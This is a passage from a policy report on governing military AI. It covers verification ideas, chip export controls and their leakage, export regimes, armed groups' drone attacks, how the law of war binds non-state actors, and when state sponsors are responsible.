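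This would be much less intrusive than reading all the code. But the army would have to convince inspectors that the other munitions had the same connection and that nobody would alter it later. It might also worry that inspectors would learn how to jam the signal. Kallenborn (2025) suggests looking for evidence after an attack instead, using methods from drone forensics. That avoids opening arsenals in peacetime, though a drone that explodes on its target may leave little to examine.

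Monitoring computing power is another possibility. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Such runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and the chips could keep tamper-evident records. The agreement would aim to give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it.

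Daley warns that the records could also reveal how fast a laboratory works or which sites support secret projects, and that better AI would make such information easier to extract. A state that feared this would share less, its rival would become more suspicious and ask for more, and the first state would have even more to fear. Better monitoring tools could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley wants the records to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a government determined to spy.

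Even if it worked, a limit based on computing power would miss many weapons. Training software to recognise tanks takes far less computing power than training a leading language model. A limit is better suited to the large models behind some decision-support systems, but knowing that a company had trained such a model would not reveal whether an army used it to choose targets.

The Incidents at Sea rules and the Vienna Document's procedures for incidents need the least change to work for military AI. Drafters could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention in defining weapons by their purpose, but they do not yet have a way to check an AI system's purpose by inspection. Counting and inspecting weapons, as in the nuclear treaties, would still limit the number of drones or missiles but would not show what their software can do.

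The 1963 nuclear test ban offers a precedent for agreeing first on limits that don't require intrusive inspections. Negotiators had sought a complete ban, but underground tests could not always be distinguished from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and they failed to agree. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required intrusive checks. Scientists later spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for a full ban. American and Chinese engineers could start similar work on a retired drone with its secret parts removed, while their navies agreed on how close working drones may come to each other's forces.

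## Can military AI be kept from spreading?

Rules on how drones and ships behave restrain only the armed forces that accept them, while non-proliferation aims to keep military AI from everyone else. Its supporters think rivals can cooperate on this while competing in most other areas. The United States and China both intend to keep building military AI, but neither gains if a terrorist group or a reckless government also gets it.

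### The case for a great-power bargain

The fullest version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). They think the threat of sabotage can restrain great powers, which have a lot to lose. "Rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) are less predictable, so governments have to limit what they can do. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation, and later helped Russia secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect self-preservation to motivate similar cooperation on AI.

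Their plan begins with advanced chips, which they want governments to treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient and any planned resale, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also determine which country it was in by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad. AI companies would guard their model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, and would check who their customers were. States would agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

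The plan does not try to keep AI from the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting model weights from a superpower's spies is implausible, and suggest that the United States and China compete in making chips and drones instead. This should make the agreement easier for China to accept. But the plan covers only part of what Shanahan proposed, because a great power that bombed civilians would still be a partner in the agreement.

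*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes much further, proposing that states build the means to halt advanced AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They expect that, under light regulation, companies will openly release highly capable models. They also point out that if rivals restrain each other by threatening sabotage, laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out non-state actors but weak enough for rival governments to see in. That balance would be hard to maintain, because a flaw that only an intelligence agency can exploit this year may be exploitable by a criminal gang next year.

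### What governments could withhold

"Military AI" covers at least six things that a government might try to deny, and they come from different suppliers.

| What | Main suppliers | Existing controls | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weapons | Arms makers in the United States, Israel, Turkey, China, Iran and elsewhere | National export licences | Resale, capture, sales by less careful states |
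| Components | Makers of consumer drones, cameras and small computers, many of them Chinese | Licences for some parts, sanctions on some buyers | Online shops and resellers |
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia and AMD, using factories mostly in Taiwan | American export licences | Smuggling, front companies, computers rented abroad |
| Model weights | American and Chinese AI companies | The companies' own security | Theft and open release |
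| Training data | Armies, satellite-image companies, public collections | Military secrecy, licences for some technical data | Footage and labelled images posted online |
| Expertise | Universities, companies, former soldiers | Visas, limits on sharing sensitive technology with foreigners | Publications and job changes |

Denying access to a technology works best when the technology has few suppliers and is hard to copy. Advanced chips come closest to meeting both conditions, since only a handful of companies can make them. Model weights also come from few suppliers, but a thief or a publisher can copy them while the owner keeps the original. Officials can count physical components, but so many shops sell them for harmless purposes that the counts are of little use.

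A militia that wants a drone that can recognise lorries by itself can buy the aircraft, camera and small computer from civilian shops, and programs that recognise vehicles have ordinary uses such as counting traffic. The militia doesn't need to buy a finished weapon, so the strictest controls do not affect it. It may, however, lack somebody who can make the parts work together reliably. Expertise is therefore the scarcest thing it needs, and also the hardest for governments to control without hurting themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would send their skills abroad.

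Training data gets less attention than chips, but it can matter more for advanced weapons. If an army has years of labelled footage of camouflaged tanks, keeping it secret probably slows a rival state, which cannot download such footage elsewhere. Secrecy would hardly slow a militia that wants to find ordinary lorries on open roads.

Companies decide much of what spreads. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated in 2025. Participants worried that companies have a commercial reason to sell the same product to as many civilian and military customers as they can. Large technology companies often have some programme on responsible use, while specialised defence companies may not. No authoritative framework exists for applying the law of war within either kind of company. Participants suggested end-user agreements, in which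 the buyer promises to limit who uses the product, and technical ways to trace where it goes. Some also suggested licences based on how risky a system would be if it spread.

### Three export regimes and what they miss

Governments already have arrangements to control the spread of weapons, and could extend them to military AI. The most relevant are the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arms Trade Treaty. Under the first two, which are voluntary, supplier countries keep common lists of controlled items and apply them through their own laws. The Arms Trade Treaty is legally binding. None of the three has a separate entry for AI.

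| | Drones | Software | Some states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Mainly those that can fly 300 km or more | Programs designed for the listed missiles and drones | China, Iran, Israel, Pakistan |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Military drones, and civilian ones that can stay up long enough | Military programs, and some civilian ones unless they are already public | China, Iran, Israel, Pakistan |
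| Arms Trade Treaty (in force 2014) | Armed drones, which most parties treat as combat aircraft | No mention | India, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |

The missile regime began as an effort to stop the spread of vehicles that could deliver a nuclear weapon, so it sorts them by range and payload. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting anything that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but have more freedom to sell smaller systems. A large drone that a pilot steers throughout its flight could therefore be in the strictest category, while a loitering munition like the Harpy, which chooses its own target but has a warhead of only a few dozen kilograms, falls well below the threshold. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, partly because Chinese companies were winning customers that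 American ones had to refuse.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and covers a much wider range of goods. It has one list for munitions and another for civilian goods with military uses. A civilian drone is on the second list if it can fly out of its operator's sight for an hour, or for half an hour if it can also handle strong gusts. A drone whose battery lasts 25 minutes is therefore not listed, even if its software is good at finding targets. The list also exempts software already in the public domain. Open-weight models would most likely qualify for this exemption, so members would have the least control over the models that spread most easily.

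The Arms Trade Treaty comes closest to Shanahan's idea of denying weapons to those who break the law of war. A party may not export arms if it knows that the buyer would use them for genocide, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Otherwise, it must assess the risk of serious violations and refuse the sale if that risk is overriding. Each exporter judges its own customers, so rivals do not have to agree on which states are lawbreakers, but two exporters can reach opposite conclusions about the same army. More than 110 states have joined. The United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it, and Russia never signed.

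The Harpy's history shows how much export control depends on pressure from outside these regimes. When Israel sold it to China in the 1990s, neither country was a member of the missile regime or the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Israel had said it would follow the missile rules. About a decade later, China sent parts back to Israel for work that the United States regarded as an upgrade. The United States objected strongly, and Israel gave way and then tightened its export law. Israel was an ally that depended on American weapons, so the same bilateral pressure would not work on Iran, and probably not on China.

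The voluntary lists also change slowly. Suppose a Wassenaar member proposed adding software that selects people as targets. Experts would first have to define that software in a way that excluded pedestrian detection in ordinary cars. All 42 members would then have to accept the definition at their yearly meeting, and each would have to write it into national law. Russia could block the proposal, and members have struggled to agree on controls for new technology since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several governments responded by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment without waiting for consensus. This is faster, but buyers can still turn to suppliers in countries without those controls.

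### American chip rules in December 2026

The strictest controls on AI today are American rules on chips, which the US government can change on its own. They also apply to advanced chips made abroad if the makers use American technology, and nearly all of them do.

Officials normally refuse to license the most advanced chips for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, confirmed in guidance in May that this also applies to companies with headquarters in those countries, wherever they operate. Since January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed officials to decide case by case on sales to China of slightly older chips, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. An American laboratory must test samples first, and the seller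 may send China no more than half as many chips of that model as it has sold to customers in the United States. The seller must also certify that the sale does not breach the rules on military use, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

A second rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries without bringing them into China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million on the bureau's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to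 get a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The November rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that traders there will pass chips on. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

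By contrast, the only export control written for model weights has been removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, introduced the control, which covered the weights of some advanced closed models but not open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally removed the control.

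These rules mainly target China, so they are a poor fit for the bargain that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar said that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Even *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates smuggling with a company in Singapore that illegally sends its chips to China. China has little reason to help the United States track chips if the tracking would mostly catch Chinese buyers. It might still track its own chips, for the same reason it guards its plutonium.

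The remote-access rule would also miss most rogue actors. A militia that rented 50 chips would be far below the limit, which applies only to customers from the embargoed countries anyway. Other American laws forbid doing business with listed terrorist groups, but they work only if the data centre knows who its customer is. Checking the identity of small customers would do more to detect such groups than counting the chips used by large ones.

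The figures on leakage are poor, but they suggest that many chips get through. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that is roughly a million chips.

Legal sales seem to have been much smaller. The bureau licensed the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*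 (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies highlighted by the House committee that released the records are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. The United States has therefore approved sales to companies on that list while restricting what a data centre in Brazil can buy.

China has limited the legal trade too. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that by August Beijing was admitting H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese-made chips had by then taken over much of the market. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). This matters for non-proliferation because if China makes good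 chips, it can also export them. Washington would then need Beijing's help to keep chips from a third country, and American policy has for years given Beijing reasons to refuse.

### How much time denial buys

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for chip controls on the finding that a model's scores on standard tests have a correlation above 95% with the computing power used to train it. This is good evidence that a group without many chips cannot train a leading model, but much weaker evidence that the group cannot use one. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and a group can download an open-weight model for free and remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

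The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model becomes able to plan a serious attack on a power grid in January, and open models reach the same level in September. Perfect security at the company that built the closed model would then delay the spread of that capability by eight months. Governments could use that time to find out what the model makes possible and help grid operators fix the weaknesses. If they did neither, the delay would do little more than postpone the attack.

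The chip threshold will also become less effective if training methods keep improving. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, 760 chips could do what takes about 6,800 today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to maintain its effect, and more and more ordinary businesses would need licences.

An agreement not to publish the most dangerous weights could delay their spread longer than either measure, because most people get these models from published weights. It would have to include China, since Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models. They would lose more than their American rivals, which already keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors would therefore require more of Beijing than it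 appears to. Chinese experts already count the spread of dangerous knowledge to terrorists as a loss of control, so the two governments may at least see the same danger. They would still have to agree on a test for which models are too dangerous to publish, and on who would run it.

Small systems are harder to control. Recognising vehicles in pictures is an old problem in computing, and the programs that do it can run on cheap hardware powered by a drone's battery. This hardware performs far below the threshold for American chip controls, and regulators could not lower the threshold enough to cover it without also covering cars, security cameras and telephones. Ukrainian military intelligence has reported finding Nvidia's small computers for robots in Russian drones, despite years of sanctions. If Russia can still get them while under close watch, a determined armed group probably can too.

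Controls may still limit how many such weapons a group can build. Building ten drones takes only a few online orders, while building a thousand takes motors and batteries in quantities that a supplier or customs officer might notice. The weapons also need explosives and detonators, which most governments already control. Officials trying to keep an armed group from using autonomous drones may do better to watch those purchases than to look for the software.

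Decision-support systems fall somewhere in between. A pariah state that wants software to combine satellite images, intercepted calls and drone video for a whole army needs servers, a capable model and a steady supply of data. Denial is easiest if the state rents the model or the images from a foreign company, because the company keeps control of the product and can close the account later. The state can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would be somewhat weaker, and the state would still have to find the data.

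### Who gives something up

Supporters of any such regime have to answer the complaint that it preserves the lead of countries that already have the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divided states in a similar way. Under the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, great powers would continue building AI weapons while denying AI chips to states they regard as pariahs.

The UNIDIR consultations show that many governments want both protection from armed groups and more technology for themselves. Afina found concern about armed groups in every region, especially among African states. Some participants saw civil wars as a greater danger than wars between states. Most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad, and many want suppliers to transfer knowledge along with the product. Participants also valued open-source AI because poorer countries can afford it, although they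 recognised that it makes the spread of military AI to armed groups harder to stop.

Much of the criticism concerned the REAIM summits. Some critics said that the gap between countries that build AI and those that do not had received too little attention in the summits' earlier documents. Some saw the process as Western-led and suspected double standards. Others noted that the documents were voluntary and set no higher expectations for states that make advanced systems than for those that buy them.

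The November chip rule gives this complaint some support. In the five countries it adds, qualifying American-owned companies can receive chips without the new licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor could therefore have to wait for Washington's permission while an American competitor there does not. American officials can more easily investigate and punish a company at home, which gives them a reason for the difference. But a Malaysian minister would find it hard to present the rule as a shared effort against terrorism.

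In a civil war, controls can also hinder the government more than the militia it is fighting. For example, an army might apply to buy surveillance drones with software that spots armed men, because a militia is raiding villages near the border. The supplier's government might take nine months to refuse the application, while the militia orders its parts online. The refusal may still be right if the army has a record of bombing villages that it suspects of helping the militia, since better drones could help it kill more civilians. The Arms Trade Treaty would require a party to consider that risk. But the army would still see the refusal only as foreigners leaving it weaker than its enemy.

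The usual reply is to pair controls with assistance, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Suppliers could offer equipment that detects and jams drones, along with training and access to testing ranges. None of these would be much help to a militia that captured them. Participants in the consultations asked for help with procurement in particular, because a small defence ministry often cannot check a foreign company's claims about its product.

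Assistance also has drawbacks. A supplier could offer computing time in a supervised data centre instead of selling chips, and cut off a customer who misused it. That would limit the spread of hardware but create the reliance on foreign suppliers that some participants want to reduce. Rich countries are also cutting aid budgets, and participants asked which institution would deliver the training.

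The American programme to secure Soviet weapons suggests a bargain that might work. The United States paid for fences, guards and the destruction of old missiles, and Russia accepted because it needed the money and did not want to lose the weapons either. A supplier of military drones could pay for a buyer's storage sites and record-keeping, and require a count of the last delivery before sending the next. If a tenth of the drones were missing, the two governments would have to find out where they went before any more were sent.

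## Can an agreement reach armed groups that ignore the law of war?

Counting a government's drones before each new delivery would not affect the many drones that armed groups get elsewhere. In the five years to December 2025, 469 non-state groups attacked with drones at least once, and 58 of them first did so in 2025, according to *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) by ACLED, which monitors political violence worldwide. The total includes gangs and drug cartels as well as insurgents. Arms treaties are open only to states, so an agreement on military AI would have to reach these groups indirectly.

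### Counting the attacks

*African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the most recent figures for West Africa, using ACLED data up to mid-November 2026. ACLED attributes 187 drone attacks since 2023, or about five a month, to JNIM, al-Qaida's affiliate in the region. In the first attack, a quadcopter dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. By April 2026, JNIM and its separatist ally, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), were using explosive drones in a joint assault on Mali's army and the Russian force that supports it. The allies account for 235 drone attacks between them, in four countries.

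Other groups in the region use drones much less. Islamic State West Africa Province made seven drone attacks from January to October 2025, compared with one in all of 2024. These figures come from a UN monitoring team's report, which accompanies the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026). The group carried out more than 500 attacks in total in those ten months, so drones accounted for less than 1.5% of them.

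West Africa also accounts for only a small share of the world's drone attacks by non-state groups. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90% of them in the Middle East and North Africa. In Sudan, where the army is fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), drones killed at least 2,670 combatants and civilians in 2025, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

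Monitors can disagree widely about the same country. The Guardian reported that ACLED counted 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. Attacks roughly quadrupled by ACLED's count and rose more than fivefold by the ministry's. ACLED's method may explain some of the difference between the counts. According to its *The war from the sky* (2025), ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records a strike during a gun battle as part of the battle.

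Sometimes it isn't clear whether anyone used a drone. Islamic State fighters attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, on 29 January 2026. Some reports described drones, while others described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades (Serwat, 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*).

None of these figures is a count of war crimes. Most of the attacks in Colombia targeted police, army patrols and rival groups. A rebel who bombs an army patrol commits a crime under Colombian law, but IHL allows either side in a war to attack the other's soldiers.

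### Remote pilots and AI

Remote pilots steer the Malian groups' drones using a live video feed. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe one that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, but the footage could look the same whether a skilled pilot or tracking software was steering. None of the counts above identifies an attack in which an armed group's weapon chose its own target. Even the UN report on the Kargu-2 in Libya concerned forces fighting for the recognised government.

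This could change quickly. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives armed groups a reason to want drones that don't need the link, and the software for them is cheap. Some cases may also have gone unnoticed because nobody examined the wreckage.

The evidence that terrorists use AI in other ways is better. In February 2026 the UN monitoring team reported that their skill with AI was growing, mainly in propaganda, but found no sudden jump in capability. A report that Guterres circulated in July called AI a recurring feature of terrorist activity. It mentioned investigations that had found terrorists using AI to select targets and evade the police, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026). Selecting targets could mean asking a chatbot about a building or using AI to analyse hours of video. Both are forms of decision support, which a treaty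 limited to autonomous weapons would not cover.

### How the law binds groups that signed nothing

Article 3, which is the same in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets minimum standards for "each Party to the conflict" in a civil war. Lawyers usually explain that these standards bind rebels because a state can bind everyone on its territory when it ratifies a treaty, as it can through its criminal law. Rebels may find this unconvincing, because they are fighting the government that ratified the treaty. Another explanation is that a group that fights like an army or governs territory takes on the duties that come with doing so.

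Common Article 3 protects people who are not fighting, or who have stopped. It bans murder, torture and hostage-taking, but contains little on how to choose a target. Additional Protocol II of 1977 adds a ban on attacking civilians. It applies only when a government is fighting a group that controls enough territory to sustain its operations and apply the protocol. Mali is a party, so the protocol probably covers JNIM's war against the Malian army. It does not cover JNIM's clashes with Islamic State in the Greater Sahara, which the monitoring team recorded in 2025, because both sides are armed groups.

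Customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, fills most of this gap. In a 2005 study, the ICRC listed 161 customary rules and concluded that most of them, including distinction, proportionality and precaution, also apply in civil wars. A JNIM pilot who sees a crowded market on the screen therefore has the same duty as a pilot in Mali's air force not to attack it.

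IHL applies only if the fighting is intense enough and the group is organised enough. Some of the gangs in ACLED's total probably do not meet both conditions, in which case police have to deal with them under criminal law. Rules on battlefield AI would not affect such a gang, even if it had the same drones as JNIM.

A new protocol on autonomous weapons would not automatically apply in civil wars either. The CCW originally dealt mainly with wars between states. In 2001 its parties amended it so that the convention and its existing protocols also bind each side in a civil war. But the amendment applies only to states that accept it, and it lets the drafters of any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 choose a different scope. The expert group that starts work in March 2027 will have to decide whether its text covers civil wars. If the text covers only wars between states, it will set no rules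 for most of the wars that armed groups fight. Even if it covers civil wars, it will create no legal duties for armed groups if it is non-binding.

### Why the law changes so little

A soldier who obeys the law of war can't be tried merely for fighting, but a rebel who obeys it can. A rebel pilot who attacks only army vehicles may still face a murder or treason charge, so sparing civilians brings little legal benefit. Additional Protocol II asks governments to grant broad amnesties once a war ends, but this may be a weak incentive for fighters who don't expect to survive the war.

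Rebels also fight with fewer resources. A militia that camped in open country, away from civilians, would be an easy target for jets and helicopters. Armed groups sometimes argue that the law favours whoever can afford precise weapons. Cheap drones weaken this argument, because their pilots can often see on live video who is near the target before striking.

Courts act slowly and reach few people. In 2024 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted Al Hassan of crimes committed in 2012 and 2013, when he helped run the Islamic police in Timbuktu for a group that later became part of JNIM. The court issued a warrant for JNIM's leader, Iyad Ag Ghaly, in 2017 but has not tried him. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would leave the court.

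Many governments fear that talking to armed groups about the law will make the groups look legitimate. Common Article 3 provides that applying it does not change any party's legal status, but the fear still shapes national law. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" to listed terrorist groups, even for training in how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. An American charity could therefore face prosecution for teaching a listed group's drone pilots the rule on surrender.

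### What the Security Council requires of states

The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, whether or not that member agrees. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* did so for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States may not support non-state actors that seek these weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them, and must control related materials through measures such as physical security, border checks and export licences.

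The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers. It does not rely on any definition of "terrorist" (Datan 2005, *Security Council Resolution 1540*). This avoids an old dispute, because governments have never agreed on how to distinguish terrorists from legitimate resistance.

A group's status under the definition can still change. Under a 2017 law, the RSF was part of Sudan's armed forces until it went to war with the army in 2023. Ahmed al-Sharaa led a Syrian group on the UN terrorism list and is now Syria's interim president. Selling drones to either could have counted as supplying a state in one year and a non-state group in another.

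Resolution 1540 covers unmanned systems only if they can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed" to do so, which excludes an ordinary armed drone. Its record as a model is also hard to judge. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* says the resolution "was not easily adopted", but nearly all states have since reported on how they apply it. These reports mainly show which laws a state has passed, and a state with good laws may still have poorly guarded laboratories. Terrorists have rarely used nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the resolution may be only part of the reason, because such weapons are also hard to make.

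A similar Council resolution on autonomous weapons would mainly help against people who support rebels from abroad, since nearly every country already punishes rebels for owning bombs. A trader who sends drone parts to a militia may break no law at home if that country has not banned the group. The resolution could require every country to make this a crime, although prosecutors would still have to prove that the trader knew who the customer was.

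Resolution 2370 (2017) deals with ordinary weapons. Its preamble strongly condemns the flow of drones and their components to Islamic State, al-Qaida and "illegal armed groups and criminals" (UN Security Council). The resolution repeats an existing duty not to supply terrorists with weapons, but most of its new provisions only urge or encourage states to act. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Urges Greater Collective Effort to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2017), Senegal wanted the resolution to spell out states' obligation to prevent direct and indirect sales to terrorists.

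The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, but its members immediately accused each other. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that weapons don't just "fall" into terrorists' hands and that "too often they were pushed", and she named Iran. Russia's ambassador said that some governments' secret services were organising deliveries. Both countries could vote for the resolution because it named no violators.

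The number of groups using drones has risen sharply since 2017, and there is no sign that the resolution stopped the spread. The rise doesn't prove that the resolution failed, because drones also became much cheaper and better, and the number might have risen faster without it.

The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee has added non-binding guidance. Its Delhi Declaration of 2022 covers terrorists' use of the internet, new payment methods and drones. The Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles followed in 2023, and TRENDS MENA described them as the first UN document of their kind on terrorists' use of drones. On country visits in 2026, the committee's staff still found armed drones to be a global concern, and they urged governments to apply the principles.

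A speaker at a 2026 meeting said drone rules were fragmented and national capacities limited (United Nations, 2026, transcript). The speaker also said a UN programme had certified 130 operators and 14 trainers in seven countries, including Ghana, Niger and Togo. Practical help like this may matter more than another declaration, though 130 operators is a small number for seven countries.

Political support for this work is also weakening. In July 2026 the United States forced a vote on the General Assembly's counter-terrorism strategy, which members had always renewed by consensus. The vote was 140 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. The Security Council still expressed concern on 11 September about terrorists' growing misuse of drones against critical infrastructure and public places, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of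 terrorist attacks* (2026).

### What the landmine treaty did about armed groups

The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Convention reaches armed groups through national law. Article 9 requires each member state to use criminal penalties and other measures to prevent and punish banned activity by anyone under its jurisdiction or control. A Colombian guerrilla who lays a mine therefore breaks Colombian law, even though the guerrilla's commanders never signed the treaty.

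Armed groups in Colombia have kept laying mines, as have groups in Myanmar, which is not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. Criminal laws work poorly where the police can't go. A government fighting a rebel army can already charge the rebels with far more serious crimes, so one more offence is unlikely to deter them.

The treaty has probably done more through its effect on states. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which nobody can now steal or capture, and the legal trade in mines has almost stopped. Many groups have responded by making their own mines, and armed groups are now making their own drones too. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) describes one group making drones to attack the military.

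Treaty supporters can therefore reasonably argue that if states never build large numbers of autonomous weapons that target people, rebels can't loot them from a captured base. The benefit would be smaller than with mines, because a militia could assemble similar weapons from civilian parts. But factory-made weapons are likely to be more reliable, and a single captured depot could hold thousands.

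### Promises that the groups make themselves

Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, asks armed groups to sign a "deed of commitment". More than 50 have signed the deed banning anti-personnel mines. Signatories agree to stop using, making and storing the mines, to report on what they have done, and to let Geneva Call visit and check. Like Common Article 3, the deed leaves the groups' legal status unchanged. Other deeds cover children, sexual violence, health care and food.

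According to Geneva Call, signatories have destroyed thousands of mines and mostly kept their word. This assessment needs some caution because Geneva Call runs the scheme and relies on the groups' cooperation to assess it. In the Philippines, it sent missions to investigate the army's complaints that the Moro Islamic Liberation Front was laying mines after signing, but they could not always determine who had laid them.

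A state's accusation can also be wrong. The Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, signed the deed in 2006. When a mine killed several Turkish soldiers near Çukurca in 2009, the authorities first blamed the PKK. Prosecutors later charged a Turkish general over the mine, which his troops had allegedly laid.

Groups that sign tend to want recognition or hope to govern. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed in 2001 and went on to govern South Sudan, which joined the mine treaty after independence in 2011. JNIM and Islamic State have not signed and have little reason to. A deed on autonomous weapons might therefore attract groups that would have been fairly careful anyway. It could still do some good, because a group that hopes to rule a town after the war has a reason not to bomb its market.

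Promises about visible conduct would be the easiest to check, as with ships at sea. Geneva Call could much more easily find out whether a group had flown armed drones over a particular hospital than whether a person had confirmed each target.

### When a sponsor answers for the group

Governments that supply armed groups are easier to find than the groups' commanders, and they have more to lose. But a state is not legally responsible for everything done by a group it helps, and international courts have used two tests to decide when it is.

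The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set out the stricter test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had paid, armed and trained the Contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their crimes because it lacked "effective control" over the operations involved. In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test for organised groups in its *Tadić* judgment. It required "overall control", meaning that the state supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity.

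Suppose a group's drone bombs a market. The result depends on what its sponsor did.

| Sponsor's role | Overall control | Effective control |
|---|---|---|
| Pays, arms and trains the group | No | No |
| Also helps plan its general campaign | Yes | No |
| Also directs the attack on the market | Yes | Yes |

In 2007 the ICJ kept its stricter test for deciding whether a state is responsible for a group's acts, but accepted that overall control might suit the tribunal's question of whether the war was international. A state that plans a group's campaign but leaves each strike to the group could therefore make a civil war international without being responsible when the group bombs a market.

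The sponsor may still have broken other rules. In the Nicaragua case, the court found that the United States violated the bans on intervention and the use of force by arming and training the Contras. In 2007 it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, even though Serbia had not committed it.

The war in Mali shows how hard it is to prove what a sponsor did. An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians gave the group a 30-day course on using drones in 2023, but denied that they took part in its operations. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies that the country supports illegal armed groups. Even if the spokesman's account is correct, training alone would not meet either test.

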